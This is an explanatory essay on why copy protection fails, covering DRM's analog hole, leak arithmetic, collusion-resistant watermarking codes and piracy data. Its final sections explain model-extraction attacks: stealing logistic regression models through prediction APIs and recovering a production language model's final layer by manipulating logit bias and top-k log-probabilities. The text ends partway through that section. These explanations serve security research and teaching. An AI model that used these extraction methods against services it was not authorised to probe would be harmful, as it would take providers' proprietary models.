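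*Now Playing in Plaintext* (Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues, 2026), from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed that software could copy the audio during this handover. Ruytenberg lists the published paper as *Digital Hole*, presented at EuroSys in April 2026. The team's program ran beneath the operating system, where the DRM software did not detect it. It needed no extra hardware and did not exploit a bug in the DRM. It produced a digital recording without the noise a microphone would add.

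Ruytenberg and colleagues reported success with eight combinations of service and player, covering Netflix, Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Prime Video, HBO Max and Apple TV+. They selected these examples, so the results do not give a success rate. In three combinations, the audio had only Widevine's software-only protection, which earlier researchers had already defeated. The two Netflix results are the most important because the audio had the highest security level of PlayReady in one browser and of Widevine in the other, and the team knew of no earlier vulnerability in either.

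The attack captures audio but not video, and it requires full control of the computer. That requirement is a much greater obstacle for an outside attacker than for the computer's owner, and DRM vendors themselves say that their systems should resist someone with that much control.

The researchers reported the problem in September 2025 and were still waiting for the vendors' response in June 2026. They had considered five possible fixes, all with serious drawbacks:

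| Possible fix | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Send audio only through HDCP-protected outputs | Most speakers and headphones would not work, and HDCP has known weaknesses |
| Put a sealed decryption unit in the sound hardware | All existing sound devices of this type would become obsolete |
| Make the sound hardware prove that nobody has tampered with the connection | Existing devices would become obsolete, and the system would be complex to introduce |
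| Move decryption into an isolated virtual machine, protected by the processor | Most consumer processors lack the feature, and the versions that exist have known weaknesses |
| Detect software running beneath the operating system | Skilled attackers can evade detection |

Searching a customer's computer for signs of copying carries another risk. In 2005 Sony BMG sold music CDs that secretly installed software on customers' computers to restrict copying. The software hid itself so deeply in the operating system that malware could use it to hide too. A program that searches for signs of copying needs similar access, and a fault in it could do similar harm.

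Manufacturers could build sound hardware that decrypts audio, so that computers would not have to send it unencrypted. After some years, most customers would own this hardware. But the audio would still be unprotected at the loudspeaker, which works by passing a varying electric current through a coil. The current has the same shape as the sound, so anyone willing to open the case could connect a recorder to the coil. With ordinary wired headphones, they could connect it to the plug.

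### What a recording loses

DRM's defenders can concede that people will always be able to record the output but argue that the recording will be worse than the original. Ruytenberg and colleagues list this among the industry's assumptions. The strength of this argument depends on where the copier makes the recording.

Recording in the room degrades the copy most. *the analog hole* (2024) gives the examples of taping a song as it plays and aiming a phone at a television. The camera's grid of sensors does not line up with the screen's grid of pixels, which can produce rippling patterns, and a mismatch in timing can make the picture flicker. The camera also picks up reflections and loses detail in very dark and very bright areas. A microphone records the room's echo and the loudspeaker's faults along with the music. A good camera on a tripod in a dark room avoids much, but not all, of this.

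A recording from an analog socket can be far better than one made with a microphone or camera, because the signal goes straight into the recorder. In theory, an analog-to-digital converter captures every frequency below half the rate at which it measures the signal. At 48,000 measurements a second, the limit is 24,000 hertz, and people hear nothing above about 20,000. Storing each measurement as a 16-bit number adds a rounding error, but the error is roughly 96 decibels quieter than the loudest sound the file can hold. A good converter therefore loses almost nothing that a listener would notice. Cookson called the video equivalent a "nearly perfect file", although the analog sockets on many players carried a lower resolution than the best discs.

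Copying the digital signal after the device has decoded it removes even that loss, but decoded video is very large. Streaming services compress films by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. Once decoded, a high-definition film at 24 frames a second and 12 bits per pixel takes up about 75 megabytes a second, or more than 500 gigabytes for two hours, so in practice the copier has to compress it again. Wang and colleagues noted that this discards more detail. A three-minute stereo song takes up only about 35 megabytes uncompressed, so a copier can keep the decoder's exact output.

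The loss for video may be too small to matter. In *Defective by Design*, Roudot and Sabt (2026) found that Widevine's software-only version on desktop computers left the output of its decryption module unprotected. In one common configuration, the module released the film still compressed, so a copier could save the provider's own data without recompressing it. Otherwise it released decoded frames, and compressing those again caused negligible loss. These results don't cover copies made with a camera, but a copier with a desktop computer seldom needs a camera, because this method captures the film before it reaches the screen.

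Sometimes even that much effort is unnecessary. *Looney Tunes* (2021) found that Indian music services including JioSaavn and Hungama sent songs to the browser without DRM encryption, and that a freely available browser add-on could save them. Listeners who can copy songs this way have no reason to hold a microphone to a loudspeaker. People record in the room when better methods are unavailable or too much trouble, so the rarity of such recordings is poor evidence that DRM has made copying difficult.

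Recording the output reduces quality only once, because later copies can be digital. When people copied from one analog tape to another, every copy added noise. If each step adds the same amount, the tenth copy has ten times the noise power of the first, a difference of 10 decibels. A device making a digital copy only has to distinguish 1s from 0s, so it can recognise a slightly distorted 1 and write a clean 1 in its place. The thousandth digital copy of a camcorder recording therefore has the same quality as the first. One person with good equipment can set the quality for everyone who copies the file afterwards.

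Whether that quality is good enough depends on what else people can get and what they want the copy for. A shaky recording from a cinema has some value while the film is showing nowhere else, and almost none after a clean copy appears. Someone who wants thirty seconds of a television show to illustrate a review will not mind a little blur, but a listener who pays extra for lossless music probably would mind hearing the room where a copy was recorded. Poor quality can therefore protect part of the market, especially sales to people who pay for high quality.

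Text is an exception because a copy made at the output can preserve all of it, whereas no camera recovers every pixel of a film. *The analog hole* mentions readers who photograph the pages of a protected e-book or type them out. Even crooked, badly lit photographs preserve every word if they are legible, and so does a careful transcript.

### A protected path to the eye or ear

In every scheme so far, the protected path ends outside the customer's body. Suppose a studio could extend it with a contact lens that decrypts a film and projects it onto the retina, or an earpiece that decrypts a song inside the ear canal. There would be no cable to tap, and a phone across the room would record nothing useful.

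The customer could still take the lens out and place it in front of a camera. Light that forms an image on a retina can also form one on a sensor, given suitable optics. The lens could be designed to work only when it detected a living eye, but the customer could then try to fool the detector, and how hard that was would depend on the engineering. Similarly, the customer could record the sound from the earpiece by placing it in an artificial ear.

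An implant that sent signals straight to the nerves would make recording harder still, because it would produce no light or sound to capture. The copier would have to tap the implant or the nerve, which might be possible but would require surgery. Premise 2 is therefore certain because light and sound cross a space that the customer controls, as they do with every screen and loudspeaker now on sale, and not simply because people must perceive the content.

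Even the implant would not stop customers from remembering what they had seen or heard. A viewer could describe the plot of a film but could not reproduce its pictures. A trained musician could write down the melody of a song and perform it, though not in the original singer's voice. A patient reader could type out an entire book by memorizing one sentence at a time.

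## Why one leaked copy can be enough, and when it is not

A studio loses little if a customer records a film and never shows the recording to anyone. The damage occurs because at least one of many customers will capture the film (premise 3) and that copy can reach everyone else (premise 4). In 2002, four Microsoft engineers examined the conditions needed for this to happen.

### What a sharing network needs

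Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the networks through which people share copied content, including file-sharing programs and discs that friends copy for each other. They made three assumptions:

1. Some users will have any widely distributed work in a form that permits copying.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
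3. Fast connections link the users.

Assumption 1 is slightly broader than premise 3 because it includes works that leak before anyone applies copy protection. Assumptions 2 and 3 supply premise 4. The engineers used "widely distributed" to mean sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and they explicitly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets.

They also listed five things a sharing network needs: a way to add new works, a network to carry them, devices to play them, a way to search, and storage. Most measures against piracy are meant to remove one of these. DRM is meant to keep new works out, and the watermark detectors that some companies wanted in every player would have removed the playing devices. Lawsuits had mostly targeted search.

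A lawsuit could badly damage a file-sharing network, as happened with Napster. Napster's users kept the songs on their own computers, but the company ran the central index. A court ordered it to block certain searches and later to police the whole network for copyrighted songs. As the index shrank, users left, which made the network less useful to those who stayed. Gnutella, a later network, had no central index. But most of its users downloaded without sharing, so a tiny fraction of the computers supplied most of the files, and copyright owners could identify the people who ran those computers. Premise 4 therefore depends on equipment and volunteers that a court can reach, unlike premise 2, which depends on physics.

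### Break once, break everywhere

Biddle and colleagues expected attackers to defeat individual devices whatever the design, so they asked how far each success would spread. They called a system's weakness "break once, break everywhere" if a method that defeats the system on one device works on all devices of that kind. Their main example was the DVD's scrambling system. The code that defeated it spread through websites and newsgroups, and people even printed it on T-shirts. In a system without this weakness, breaking one device does not help an attacker break the next.

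Fixing the weakness protects the other devices but does much less to protect the films. Someone who has defeated one device can copy every film it can play, and people who download those copies don't need to defeat a device themselves. The weakness matters most when the method of exploiting it is easier to distribute than the films, as in 1999, when DeCSS was a small program and a whole film took days to download.

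### The safe and the scheme

Schneier contrasts a safe with a copy-protection scheme, each able to defeat 99.9% of attackers. The difference depends partly on how many attackers try. If five burglars try the safe during its lifetime, the chance that at least one of them is skilled enough to open it is about 0.5%. If 10,000 hackers try the copy-protection scheme, about ten will succeed, and the chance that all 10,000 fail is roughly 1 in 22,000.

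The contrast also rests on his second law, that a hacker can write a program that lets everyone else repeat a break. A burglar who opens one safe hasn't opened any others, so a safe's owner can judge it by how well it resists a typical burglar. A studio has to worry about the best hacker who takes an interest.

The same arithmetic applies to buyers. If each buyer leaks a film with probability p, the chance that a given buyer does not leak it is 1 − p. With N buyers who act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

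1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is one in a million. With 1,000 buyers the chance of a leak is about 0.1%, and with 5 million it is about 99.3%. Better protection that halved p would only reduce the popular film's chance of a leak to about 92%. To reduce it to 1%, the studio would have to cut p to about one in 500 million.

The formula assumes that buyers act independently, but they often face the same obstacle. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody finds a way past a player's protection, and that otherwise each buyer has a two-in-a-million chance of leaking the film. The average buyer's chance is still one in a million, but the chance of a leak among 5 million buyers falls from 99.3% to about 50%. Protection that fails for all buyers or for none can therefore keep some popular films from leaking, although when it fails, many people can leak copies at once.

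The assumption also treats leakers as a random sample of buyers. Someone who intends to leak a film can buy it, and organised release groups routinely do. A film with only 1,000 buyers isn't safe if one of them bought it to leak it. N also excludes people who handle the film before it goes on sale.

### How fast the copy travels

The darknet paper's conclusion that DRM cannot stop leaks depends on how widely people can share copies. Biddle and colleagues wrote that even sophisticated DRM would be ineffective if a network could send a work instantly to everyone who wanted it, but that even DRM with the break-once weakness would be "highly effective" if people shared only within isolated groups. They suggested that the details of a DRM design might matter less than whether the sharing network had a global search index.

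Suppose the 5 million buyers in the earlier example are split into 50,000 closed groups of 100, and nobody shares outside their own group. A leak somewhere is still almost certain, and on average there will be five. But those five leaks reach only about 500 people, or 0.01% of the buyers. Everyone else has to defeat the protection without help, because a program that breaks it can't leave the group where someone wrote it either.

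Real groups overlap. A student may share with friends at college, relatives and former schoolmates, and a few enthusiasts belong to many groups. If each group with a copy passes it to one new group a week, the number of groups with a copy doubles weekly, and five become 50,000 in about 14 weeks. If they pass it on daily, that takes about two weeks. Most cases fall between the two extremes, and the outcome then depends on how quickly the copy spreads compared with how long the work takes to earn its money. The engineers called for measurements of how quickly works spread through different kinds of network.

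### A match that is worth little tomorrow

Live sport loses its value unusually fast. In Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils recommendation to combat online piracy of live events*, the commissioner Margrethe Vestager said that such events generate most of their value during real-time transmission. A one-day delay in copying would protect nearly all the value of a football match, but only a small part of a film's. In 2002, a broadcaster hardly needed DRM to protect a live match from file-sharing networks, because they took hours to deliver a video.

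Pirates can now capture a subscriber's picture and relay it while the match is still in progress, so the copy arrives almost as fast as the original. The content's short life is then a disadvantage for the broadcaster, who has only about two hours to find the relay and get it stopped.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the effects of Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/1018* (2025) found that in most cases the illegal stream of a live event was still running when the event ended. One broadcaster reported that a single sporting event could have more than 3,000 illegal streams. It had sent over a million notices to hosting companies, which removed only 1.4% of the streams in time.

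According to the EU intellectual property office's *Findings of the monitoring exercise on the European Commission's Recommendation* (2025), sports organisers and broadcasters sent 27.3 million notices between January 2024 and June 2025, and about 11% led to a suspension. Online platforms suspended the stream in 96% of cases but received only 6% of the notices; most went to companies that rent out servers or relay traffic. Sports and broadcasting groups commissioned a parallel study from the accountants Grant Thornton, which found that companies acted on 6% of notices within 30 minutes.

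These figures come almost entirely from the senders of the notices, because the recipients supplied hardly any data. One organiser also began sending far more notices in 2025, which lowered the average. The broadcasters had already found the streams, so the low rates still suggest that the obstacle is persuading hosting companies to act quickly.

### A document with twelve readers

The darknet paper does not address cases like a confidential report sent to twelve directors. Having so few readers lowers the chance of a leak, but a director may have a strong motive to leak. At one in a million per reader, a figure meant for film buyers, a leak would be extremely unlikely. If each director instead has a 1% chance of leaking the report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%.

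The company knows all twelve readers, and they have jobs and reputations to lose, so it can lower p in ways that a studio with 5 million anonymous customers cannot. DRM may also help by preventing a careless reader from forwarding the file, but it cannot stop a determined one from photographing the pages.

Slow networks also protect the company less. A pirated film does most of its harm when many people watch it instead of paying, but a leaked report may do all its harm by reaching one journalist or competitor. In that case, the argument doesn't need premise 4, because a single leaked copy is enough even if it never spreads.

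### Tracing the leaker

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark, different in each customer's copy, that lets the seller trace a leaked copy to its source. It targets premise 3 by giving every customer a reason not to copy, though they all still can.

Video services can add such marks without preparing millions of separate films. The software company Fora Soft (2026) describes a method that the European standards body ETSI standardized in 2023. The provider makes two versions of each short segment, A and B, which look the same to a viewer. Each viewing session receives its own sequence of As and Bs. If a copy leaks, the provider reads the sequence and looks up the account. A sequence of 32 segments can distinguish about 4.29 billion sessions. If each segment lasts six seconds, the provider would need a little over three minutes of the leaked film.

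This also works on copies made through the analog hole, provided that the mark survives a camera recording. If it does, a customer's phone recording of the screen still carries the sequence that identifies the account.

Biddle and colleagues thought these marks had fewer technical problems than marks meant to make players refuse a copy. The publisher can keep the detector and its keys private, so a pirate cannot check whether an altered copy still carries the mark. They were less sure that the marks would deter copying. Detection is statistical and can wrongly identify an innocent person, and in 2002 no court had yet accepted such a mark as evidence. They added that if everyone shared films regardless, there was probably no reasonable legal response.

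For a popular film, fear of being traced would have to stop almost every would-be leaker. In the example with 5 million buyers, it would have to stop about 99.8% of them to bring the chance of a leak down to 1%. Tracing also starts only after the copy is out, when the studio can close the account or sue its holder but can't recall the film.

A live match is different because the rest of it has not yet leaked. If the provider identifies and disconnects the leaking account during the first half, viewers of the pirate stream miss the second half. Advanced Television (2026) reported on a test of this approach at Clubber TV, a live sports platform, with technology from Stegawave. The company said it detected 100% of the pirated streams and identified the subscriber accounts behind them. Many pirate services relied on the same account, so blocking it disabled several streams at once.

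The perfect score is a seller's figure from one customer, and it doesn't show how well the system would work against pirates who had prepared for it. The finding about shared accounts is more interesting because it means thousands of streams of one match can depend on a single leak. Cutting off that leak would stop them all, but pirates can respond by keeping spare accounts ready, which costs money but requires no technical skill.

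Others in the industry doubt that tracing is enough. In *Why Streaming Antipiracy Needs to Move From Reactive to Preventive* (Scardilli, 2026), Maria Malinkowitsch of the security company Verimatrix discusses the case for stopping streams earlier, or at least reducing the number of pirates to "a chasable amount". Even if the owner identifies a leak afterwards, they often have little legal recourse when the pirate is abroad. Verimatrix stands to gain from this conclusion, but the difficulty with foreign pirates is real, and Schneier raised the same one about national copyright laws.

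### Customers who compare their copies

Every customer's copy is marked differently, so two customers can find the marks by comparing their copies. Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, studied how to trace people who then alter the marks to hide their identities.

Suppose one customer's film begins with segment versions ABBA and another's with AABB. The second and fourth segments differ, so the two customers know that those segments carry marks. They can splice together a copy that reads AABA or ABBB, which matches neither of their own sequences and may match that of an innocent customer.

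Longer sequences do not help if the provider uses all of them. Two random sequences of 32 segments differ in about 16 places, so two colluders can make about 65,000 different copies. If the provider has assigned all 4.29 billion sequences, all but the two original copies match some other session.

The defence is to make the sequences much longer than needed to tell customers apart, and to look for a suspicious resemblance instead of an exact match. The length required depends on c, the number of colluders the code has to withstand. In Boneh and Shaw's construction, the length grew with c<sup>4</sup>, so doubling the number of colluders multiplied it by 16. The mathematician Gábor Tardos reduced this to c<sup>2</sup>, so doubling the colluders only quadruples the length. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) notes that he also proved that no code can improve on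 this rate of growth.

Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, explain how his code works. For each segment the provider secretly chooses a probability q, and gives each customer version B with probability q and version A otherwise. Whenever a leaked copy contains B, the provider adjusts every customer's score:

- customers who received B gain √((1 − q)/q) points;
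- customers who received A lose √(q/(1 − q)) points.

If q is 0.1, a customer with B gains 3 points and one with A loses a third of a point. The gain is larger because sharing a rare version with the leaked copy is strong evidence. An innocent customer's gains and losses cancel on average, since 0.1 × 3 equals 0.9 × ⅓. Colluders can use B only where at least one of them received it, so over many segments their combined score climbs. The provider accuses anyone whose score passes a threshold.

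Tardos's original code needed 100c<sup>2</sup>⌈ln(1/ε)⌉ segments, where ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent customer and the brackets mean rounding up. Take a service with a million customers that will accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of accusing anyone innocent. It needs an ε of one in a billion, whose logarithmic term rounds up to 21. To withstand ten colluders, the code requires

100 × 10<sup>2</sup> × 21 = 210,000 segments.

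At six seconds each, that is 350 hours of video. Even three colluders would require 18,900 segments, or more than 31 hours.

Blayer and Tassa later proved that about a quarter of the original code length is enough, and in their simulations less than 8% was usually enough. For ten colluders, 8% would be 16,800 segments, or 28 hours of video. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) gives a lower limit on the length of 2 ln(2) c<sup>2</sup> ln(n/ε<sub>1</sub>), where n is the number of customers and ε<sub>1</sub> is the risk of accusing any innocent one. The limit holds strictly only for large groups of colluders, but for ten it suggests about 2,900 segments, or nearly five hours. With one mark per six-second segment, no code could reliably trace ten colluders from a single two-hour film.

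The provider can hide more marks in each segment, at the risk of making them visible or easier to remove. It can also wait for more evidence. Blayer and Tassa point out that pirates tend to leak repeatedly, so a code that misses them three times in four will still catch one after four leaks on average. Waiting again works better for live sport. A group that relays two-hour matches from the same accounts supplies 28 hours of video in 14 matches, while someone who leaks one film and stops may never supply enough to be traced.

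### The predictions of 2002

Biddle and colleagues predicted that efficient sharing networks would survive, and they have. MUSO, a company that tracks piracy and sells protection tools, counted 185.6 billion visits to piracy websites in 2025 (*2025 Piracy Trends and Insights*, 2026). That was 14.2% fewer than in 2024, but still about 55 visits for each internet user in the world. In the European Union, the average also fell, from 10.2 visits per internet user per month in 2023 to 9.2 (Bornas Cayuela, *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*, 2026).

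The engineers were less successful in predicting the form the networks would take. They thought central servers were poorly suited to illegal distribution because a court could shut down the whole service at once. They expected people to go back to sharing among friends if lawsuits also closed the global file-sharing networks. Yet public piracy websites still receive billions of visits, and in 2025 people reached them directly 57% of the time, without a search engine or a link. This may be partly because, according to the European Commission's assessment, copies of a site often appear very quickly at other addresses after a court blocks it. Friends may also be sharing a great deal, but counts of website visits wouldn't include that.

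They advised sellers to compete on convenience and low cost. Music is the closest thing to a test of that advice. Visits to music piracy sites fell by 40.3% in 2025, and MUSO credits licensed streaming services for the long decline. Stronger protection probably doesn't explain it, because the leading music piracy sites extract songs from those same services. Premise 3 is still true of music, but fewer people bother with piracy. The engineers also expected sellers to earn more without DRM. The decline isn't evidence for that, because Spotify and other services became convenient while keeping DRM.

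Comics fit the same pattern. Visits to sites for pirated books and comics fell by only 0.9%, and manga (Japanese comics) accounted for 73% of those visits. According to MUSO, fans' translations reach foreign readers sooner than licensed ones. Visits to film piracy sites fell by 30.9%, but this is harder to interpret because the Hollywood strikes of 2023 had left fewer big releases to pirate. Enforcement may also matter. MUSO attributes a fall in Britain's share of television piracy partly to years of blocking sites.

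All these figures measure visits, not how much people copied, and one visit can end in the download of thousands of songs. They also miss much of the piracy of live sport. MUSO calls sport the fastest-growing part of television piracy because its share of visits rose from 10.3% to 11.6%. But total television visits dropped so much that visits for live sport still fell, from about 9.95 billion to 9.7 billion.

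Some of those viewers may have moved to pirate subscription services, which deliver television channels over the internet to a box or an app. Customers may visit a service's website only once, to sign up, so EUIPO could not measure how much they watch. It believes this kind of piracy is growing. A survey cited by the European Commission found that more than 1.5 million households in the Nordic countries subscribed to such a service in spring 2025, 16% more than a year earlier. These households paid for pirated television, so the pirates were competing on the terms the engineers had recommended to legitimate sellers.

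## Recording a film and recording a program

A film shows the same pictures every time it plays, so a good recording of one showing is a copy of the film. A program's output depends on what its user does, so a recording of one session shows only how the program responded to those inputs. Anyone who wants its response to different inputs still needs the program.

David Honig raised this difference on a cryptography mailing list in April 2003. He repeated a point he credited to Schneier, that a single digital copy makes a work free to everyone online. He thought this was why "perhaps game-programs can be protected but non-interactive content for humans can't". He did not explain what made games different, but the likely reason is that a camcorder aimed at a game records only one person's playthrough.

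In mathematical terms, a program is a function f that gives an output f(x) for every input x. For a game, x is everything the player has done so far. Someone who records the program in use collects input-output pairs (x<sub>1</sub>, f(x<sub>1</sub>)), (x<sub>2</sub>, f(x<sub>2</sub>)) and so on. A film has only one input, pressing play, so one pair is a complete copy. For other programs, the recorded pairs amount to a copy only if they cover every input that matters or are enough to infer the rule that produces the other outputs.

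### Covering every input

A lookup table is the easiest program to copy. Suppose a courier's website gives the postage to each of 200 countries. Someone can copy the whole table with 200 queries, without knowing how the courier sets its prices. The same method would work in principle on any program with a finite number of inputs, but there are usually far too many to try.

Games vary enormously in how many different ways they can be played. An interactive film with ten two-way choices has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible routes, and a few enthusiasts could record them all. An action game might read the controller 60 times a second. Even with a single button, one second of play allows 2<sup>60</sup> different sequences of presses, which is more than a billion billion. Still, people who care only about the story may watch a recording instead of buying the game.

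Honig was right to say "perhaps", because customers usually receive the whole game on a disc or as a download. The hobbyists who modified their PlayStations copied discs and did not need to record the screen. Interactivity therefore protects a game from recording at the output (premise 2) but not from copying inside the device (premise 1). A publisher can guard against copying inside the device by running part of the game on its own server, as always-online games do.

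A chess engine is even harder to record than a simple game. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 possible sequences. After three moves each, there are about 119 million. No collection of recorded games could list the engine's reply to every position, so recording its replies does not copy the engine. But someone cheating in a tournament needs only the reply to the position on the board, and the analog hole lets them copy that as easily as a frame of a film.

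Many users of a search service send the same popular queries, so a rival that recorded the answers to those queries could serve many users without having the index or the ranking method. It would fail on unusual queries, and its recorded answers would go out of date as the web changed.

### A rule that three answers reveal

An observer who can work out the rule a program follows does not have to record every answer. Aaronson (2011), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, pointed out that nobody can copy-protect a program whose behaviour a customer can learn from its inputs and outputs. However well the seller hides the code, the customer can query the program and write a new one that behaves the same way. Aaronson was studying whether sellers could prevent copying by storing programs in quantum states, which in general cannot be copied, but even that would not work for a program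 of this kind.

Being hard to learn does not guarantee protection either. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) cites a proof that, under certain computational assumptions, some contrived programs cannot be copy-protected even though nobody can learn them from their answers. These results concern programs given to the customer. Aaronson set aside programs that stay on a server, where a customer who does not break in sees only the answers.

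Some hosted programs give themselves away almost immediately. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked logistic regression, a common method for answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model takes d numbers describing the case, called features, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to a constant called the intercept. It then converts the total into a confidence p between 0 and 1:

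p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(b + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub>)</sup>).

Here b is the intercept and the w's are the weights. Anyone who sees p can undo the conversion by calculating the log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub>.

The observer chose the x's, so each answer gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown numbers. In general, d + 1 equations are enough to find them all. With two features, three queries are enough:

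| Input (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) | Confidence | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | b = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 2 | b + w<sub>1</sub> = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | b + w<sub>2</sub> = 0 |

The intercept is therefore 1 and the weights are 1 and −1. The observer has copied the whole program from three recorded answers and can now calculate answers the service has never given. For the input (2, 5), the total is 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, so the confidence is 0.119.

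The attacker must know the form of the rule and send queries that are different enough to determine every weight. Inputs of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would reveal nothing about the second weight. The answers must also be precise. If the service rounds to three decimal places, a confidence of 1.000 shows only that the log-odds are above about 7.6.

Tramèr and colleagues tested such attacks on commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied two logistic regression models on Amazon's service, one with 650 queries and the other with 1,485. The larger attack took about two and a half minutes. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. Google then charged at least $0.50 per thousand queries to customers' models. At that rate, 1,485 queries would have cost about 74 cents.

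An obvious defence is to withhold the confidence and return only a yes or a no. Each answer shows only which side of a boundary an input lies on, so the attacker has to find the boundary by trying inputs closer and closer to it. For some types of model, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs. An attacker who sees only the answers can copy the model's decisions but can't recover its exact numbers. In the example above, doubling the intercept and both weights would change the confidences but none of the answers.

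### A rule that no feasible number of answers reveals

Alan Turing once described a small program he had set up on a computer in Manchester. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, a challenge that Bogdanov and Rosen quote at the start of their survey, *Pseudorandom Functions*. At two seconds each, recording all 10<sup>16</sup> replies would take about 630 million years.

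Turing's remark was a challenge, not a proof. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) showed how to build programs that meet the challenge, if a common cryptographic assumption holds. These programs are now called pseudorandom functions. Each contains a secret key, and anyone with the key can quickly calculate the output for any input. Without the key, no feasible procedure can distinguish the outputs from random numbers, even if the observer chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs.

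The construction starts with a generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string of bits into one twice as long that still looks random. The function applies the generator to its key and splits the result into a left half and a right half. It keeps the left half if the first bit of the input is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It then stretches and splits that half for the next bit, and continues to the end of the input. For the input 011, it keeps the left half, then the right half twice. With 128-bit inputs, the function takes only 128 steps to reach one of 2<sup>128</sup> possible endpoints.

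Goldreich and colleagues described a test that closely matches the question of copying. An observer requests a function's outputs for as many inputs as it can feasibly process, then names a new input. It receives either the true output or a random string, with equal probability, and has to say which it got. Guessing succeeds half the time, and for a pseudorandom function no feasible method does noticeably better, so the observer cannot reliably recognise the next output, let alone produce it.

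This is because a program that could predict new outputs after seeing enough old ones could also distinguish a pseudorandom function from a truly random one. Its predictions would be right for the pseudorandom function and no better than chance for the random one. By definition, no feasible test can make that distinction. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) credits this observation to Leslie Valiant, who founded the mathematical study of what programs can learn from examples.

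The recorded answers do contain enough information to identify the key. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that the number of answers needed grows only in proportion to the key's length. If each answer is 128 bits long, two or three would almost certainly rule out every 128-bit key except the right one. But there are far too many possible keys to try them all, as with the keys that encrypt films, and the security assumption is that no shortcut makes the search feasible.

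So people who can observe a program's outputs cannot necessarily copy the program. A company could run a pseudorandom function on its server, answer every query truthfully and let customers publish all the answers, and nobody else could work out the answer to a new query. This result depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and it would fail if P equalled NP. It also depends on the company keeping the key on its server. A customer who received the program could copy it, key included, without understanding how it worked.

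A pseudorandom function is a counterexample to the general claim that people can copy whatever they can observe, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. This does not mean that any particular product is as safe from copying. People do not pay for answers that look like noise, and useful programs have regularities that a learner can exploit, such as similar questions having similar answers.

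### Three grades of copying a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies numbers by learned weights, adds them up, and applies a simple nonlinear function. It is much more complicated than a logistic regression, but its designers do not build it to resist prediction. Whether someone can copy it from its answers depends partly on what counts as a copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, drew distinctions that reduce to three grades:

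- Exact extraction recovers the same architecture and all the same parameters.
- Functional equivalence requires only that the copy give the same output as the original for every possible input.
- Approximate imitation requires the copy to agree with the original on most inputs of some chosen kind, or simply to do the same task about as well.

Many types of network can't be extracted exactly from their answers alone. For example, a unit might multiply its input by 3, replace any negative result with zero, and pass the result on to be multiplied by 4. If it used 6 and 2 instead of 3 and 4, it would behave the same way, still turning 5 into 60 and −5 into 0. Rearranging the units within a layer doesn't change the answers either. An observer can at best recover one of many networks that behave alike, any of which would serve someone who wants to use the network.

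Extracting a functionally equivalent copy is practical for some networks but not for all. Jagielski and colleagues recovered one from the numerical outputs of a network with one hidden layer. They also described small networks that return zero for almost every input. An attacker may have to search through p<sup>k</sup> possibilities to find the exceptions, where p is the number of values each input can take and k grows with the size of the network. For an image with 256 brightness levels per pixel and a k of only 10, that is about 10<sup>24</sup> queries. Even many queries that return zero reveal little about the exceptions, just as many wrong guesses reveal little about a password.

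Neural networks can also compute pseudorandom functions. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) used this to show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can learn to copy every network of depth six from its answers, even if the method chooses the queries.

But these hard cases are artificial, and a company's model is unlikely to resemble them throughout. It learned its behaviour from examples, which suggests that another network could learn much of the same behaviour that way. In distillation, a new model is trained on the recorded answers of an existing one to imitate it approximately. The new model could still miss a rare behaviour, such as a special response to one sixteen-digit code, because an observer would probably never enter the code.

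### Recovering a language model's parameters

Language models are much larger than the networks in those experiments, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of some commercial models through ordinary queries. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before choosing the next token, it summarises the text so far as a list of h numbers, where h is called the hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to give a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. In the smallest of the openly available LLaMA models, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

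The attack works because h is much smaller than l. Suppose h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens. Each response would be a list of five scores, but every list would be a mixture of the same two basic lists. After two independent responses, all later ones would be combinations of those two. The attacker can therefore find h by collecting responses until new ones are only combinations of earlier ones, then counting the independent ones. The basic lists also reveal W, except that the attacker cannot tell W from WG, where G is any invertible h-by-h matrix. This is because the earlier layers could compensate for G and leave every score the same.

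The companies did not publish full lists of scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of four tokens at a time until they appeared in the top five with a fixed reference token. They then compared each one's log-probability with the reference token's and subtracted the amount they had added. They repeated this across the vocabulary to recover the full list for each prompt.

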